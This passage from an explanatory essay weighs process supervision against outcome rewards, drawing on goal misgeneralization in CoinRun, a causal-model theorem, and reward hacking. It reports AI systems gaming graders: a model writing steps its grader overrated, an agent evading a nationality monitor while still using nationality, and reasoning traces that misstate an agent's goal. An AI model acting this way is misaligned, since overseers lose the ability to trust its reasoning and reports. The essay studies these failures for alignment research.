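The verifier would miss the counterpart of policy C, which runs to the end but writes that it is going to the coin. Asking for the coin's coordinates, as Argos might, wouldn't expose this agent either, because it could find the end wall and report the spot beside it. The check can therefore help only by supplying information about the intended goal, and only if condition 3 holds.

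MONA's overseer would face the same problem. On every training level, running right makes the agent more likely to reach the coin, so the overseer would approve of it whichever goal the agent had.

Changing the levels works much better. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin on the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. The reward was unchanged, but it now distinguished between the two goals.

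This remedy depends on someone noticing that the coin's position might matter. A reasoning trace could help with that, even if it isn't part of the reward. If an agent often wrote "go to the end of the level", a developer reading its traces would know to move the coin.

### Causal models and robustness

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and so what would happen if someone changed one of them. This theorem might seem to offer stronger support for rewarding good reasons.

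Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. For example, suppose an agent has to bet on whether a lawn will be wet. Someone tells it that a gardener will dry the lawn with probability $q$ and will otherwise turn on the sprinkler. If $p$ is the probability that the sprinkler makes the lawn wet, the lawn will be wet with probability $(1-q)\,p$. An agent that always makes the best bet will switch from "wet" to "dry" when this falls below one half. If it switches at $q = 0.375$, then

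$$(1-0.375)\,p = 0.5, \qquad p = 0.8$$

The agent's bets therefore reveal how strongly the sprinkler affects the lawn. For almost all decision problems the theorem covers, enough such choices reveal the full causal model of everything that affects the agent's success.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent whose regret, the average shortfall from the best possible result, is at most $\delta$. The agent's choices reveal an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for finding good policies after a change.

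To count as robust under the theorem, an agent has to cope with every mixture of a broad class of changes, including changes to things it can't observe, so a classifier that works in one new hospital needn't have a causal model. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions and classifications, so it doesn't apply directly to CoinRun or to a robot.

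Where the theorem applies, it shows that a robust agent must have learned a causal model, even if it was trained only on outcomes. It doesn't show that process rewards produce such models. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that training across many environments encourages agents to learn them. That supports varied training, such as moving the coin, more than it supports grading explanations.

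The theorem also concerns the agent's choices, not its text. Policy C could write a good causal explanation of what makes a tool a hammer and still choose by colour. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's objective is known and fixed, but in CoinRun the agent learned the wrong objective. An agent like that could use an excellent causal model of the level to reach the end wall instead of the coin.

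### Can a process reward be gamed too?

A process reward is itself a specification of what the developer wants. If a model can exploit a flawed test of its answers, it can also exploit a flawed test of its reasoning. The developer could add a second verifier to check the first, but that verifier would need a specification too. This regress suggests that process supervision moves the specification problem from answers to reasoning without solving it.

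The failures in earlier sections fit the argument, especially the mathematics model that learned to write steps its grader overrated. Heath similarly notes about MONA that a learned overseer brings back the problem of oversight in another form. Even correct labels didn't remove the problem in the coding experiment, where honest answers came with reasoning about how to cheat.

Adding more scores can also create new problems. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) examines failures caused by how training combines several rewards. In an invented example, a model earns up to one point for accuracy and up to one for citing sources. If accuracy is hard to improve and citations are easy to add, training may produce heavily cited answers that are no more accurate. The total score rewards this unwanted result even though each separate score measures what it should. Averaging several reward models doesn't fully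 solve this kind of problem, because they tend to share systematic errors.

The best reply to the regress argument is that some specifications are much easier to check than others. Deciding whether a bank should make a particular loan requires a view of fairness and a prediction about the borrower, but checking whether the decision changes when only the applicant's nationality changes requires neither. Similarly, a program can tell whether a chess move gives check without knowing whether it is a good move. Farquhar and colleagues make the related argument that overseers can judge a plan more easily than they could devise and carry it out. They advise developers to use the largest steps that an overseer can evaluate accurately.

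How well this works depends on what the developer checks. The monitor in the loan experiment looked for references to nationality, and the agent passed this check while still using nationality. A penalty for decisions that changed with nationality would have targeted the behaviour directly. But an agent could pass that check too by relying on a closely related detail, such as place of birth, if the applications included it. The developer would have to think of this and test for it separately.

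A claim can also be easy to check but not worth checking. For example, Argos could confirm a jeep's location when the question was about its spare tyre. For the regress to stop, a check has to be reliable and closely connected to what the developer wants. Checks on arithmetic and formal proofs come close, although someone still has to make sure the problem or theorem is the one people care about.

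Thirty-year forecasts and government policy are much further from it. Ought most wanted process supervision for these tasks, because their outcomes arrive too late to train on. But without those outcomes, it is also hard to check whether the supervisors are rewarding the right steps.
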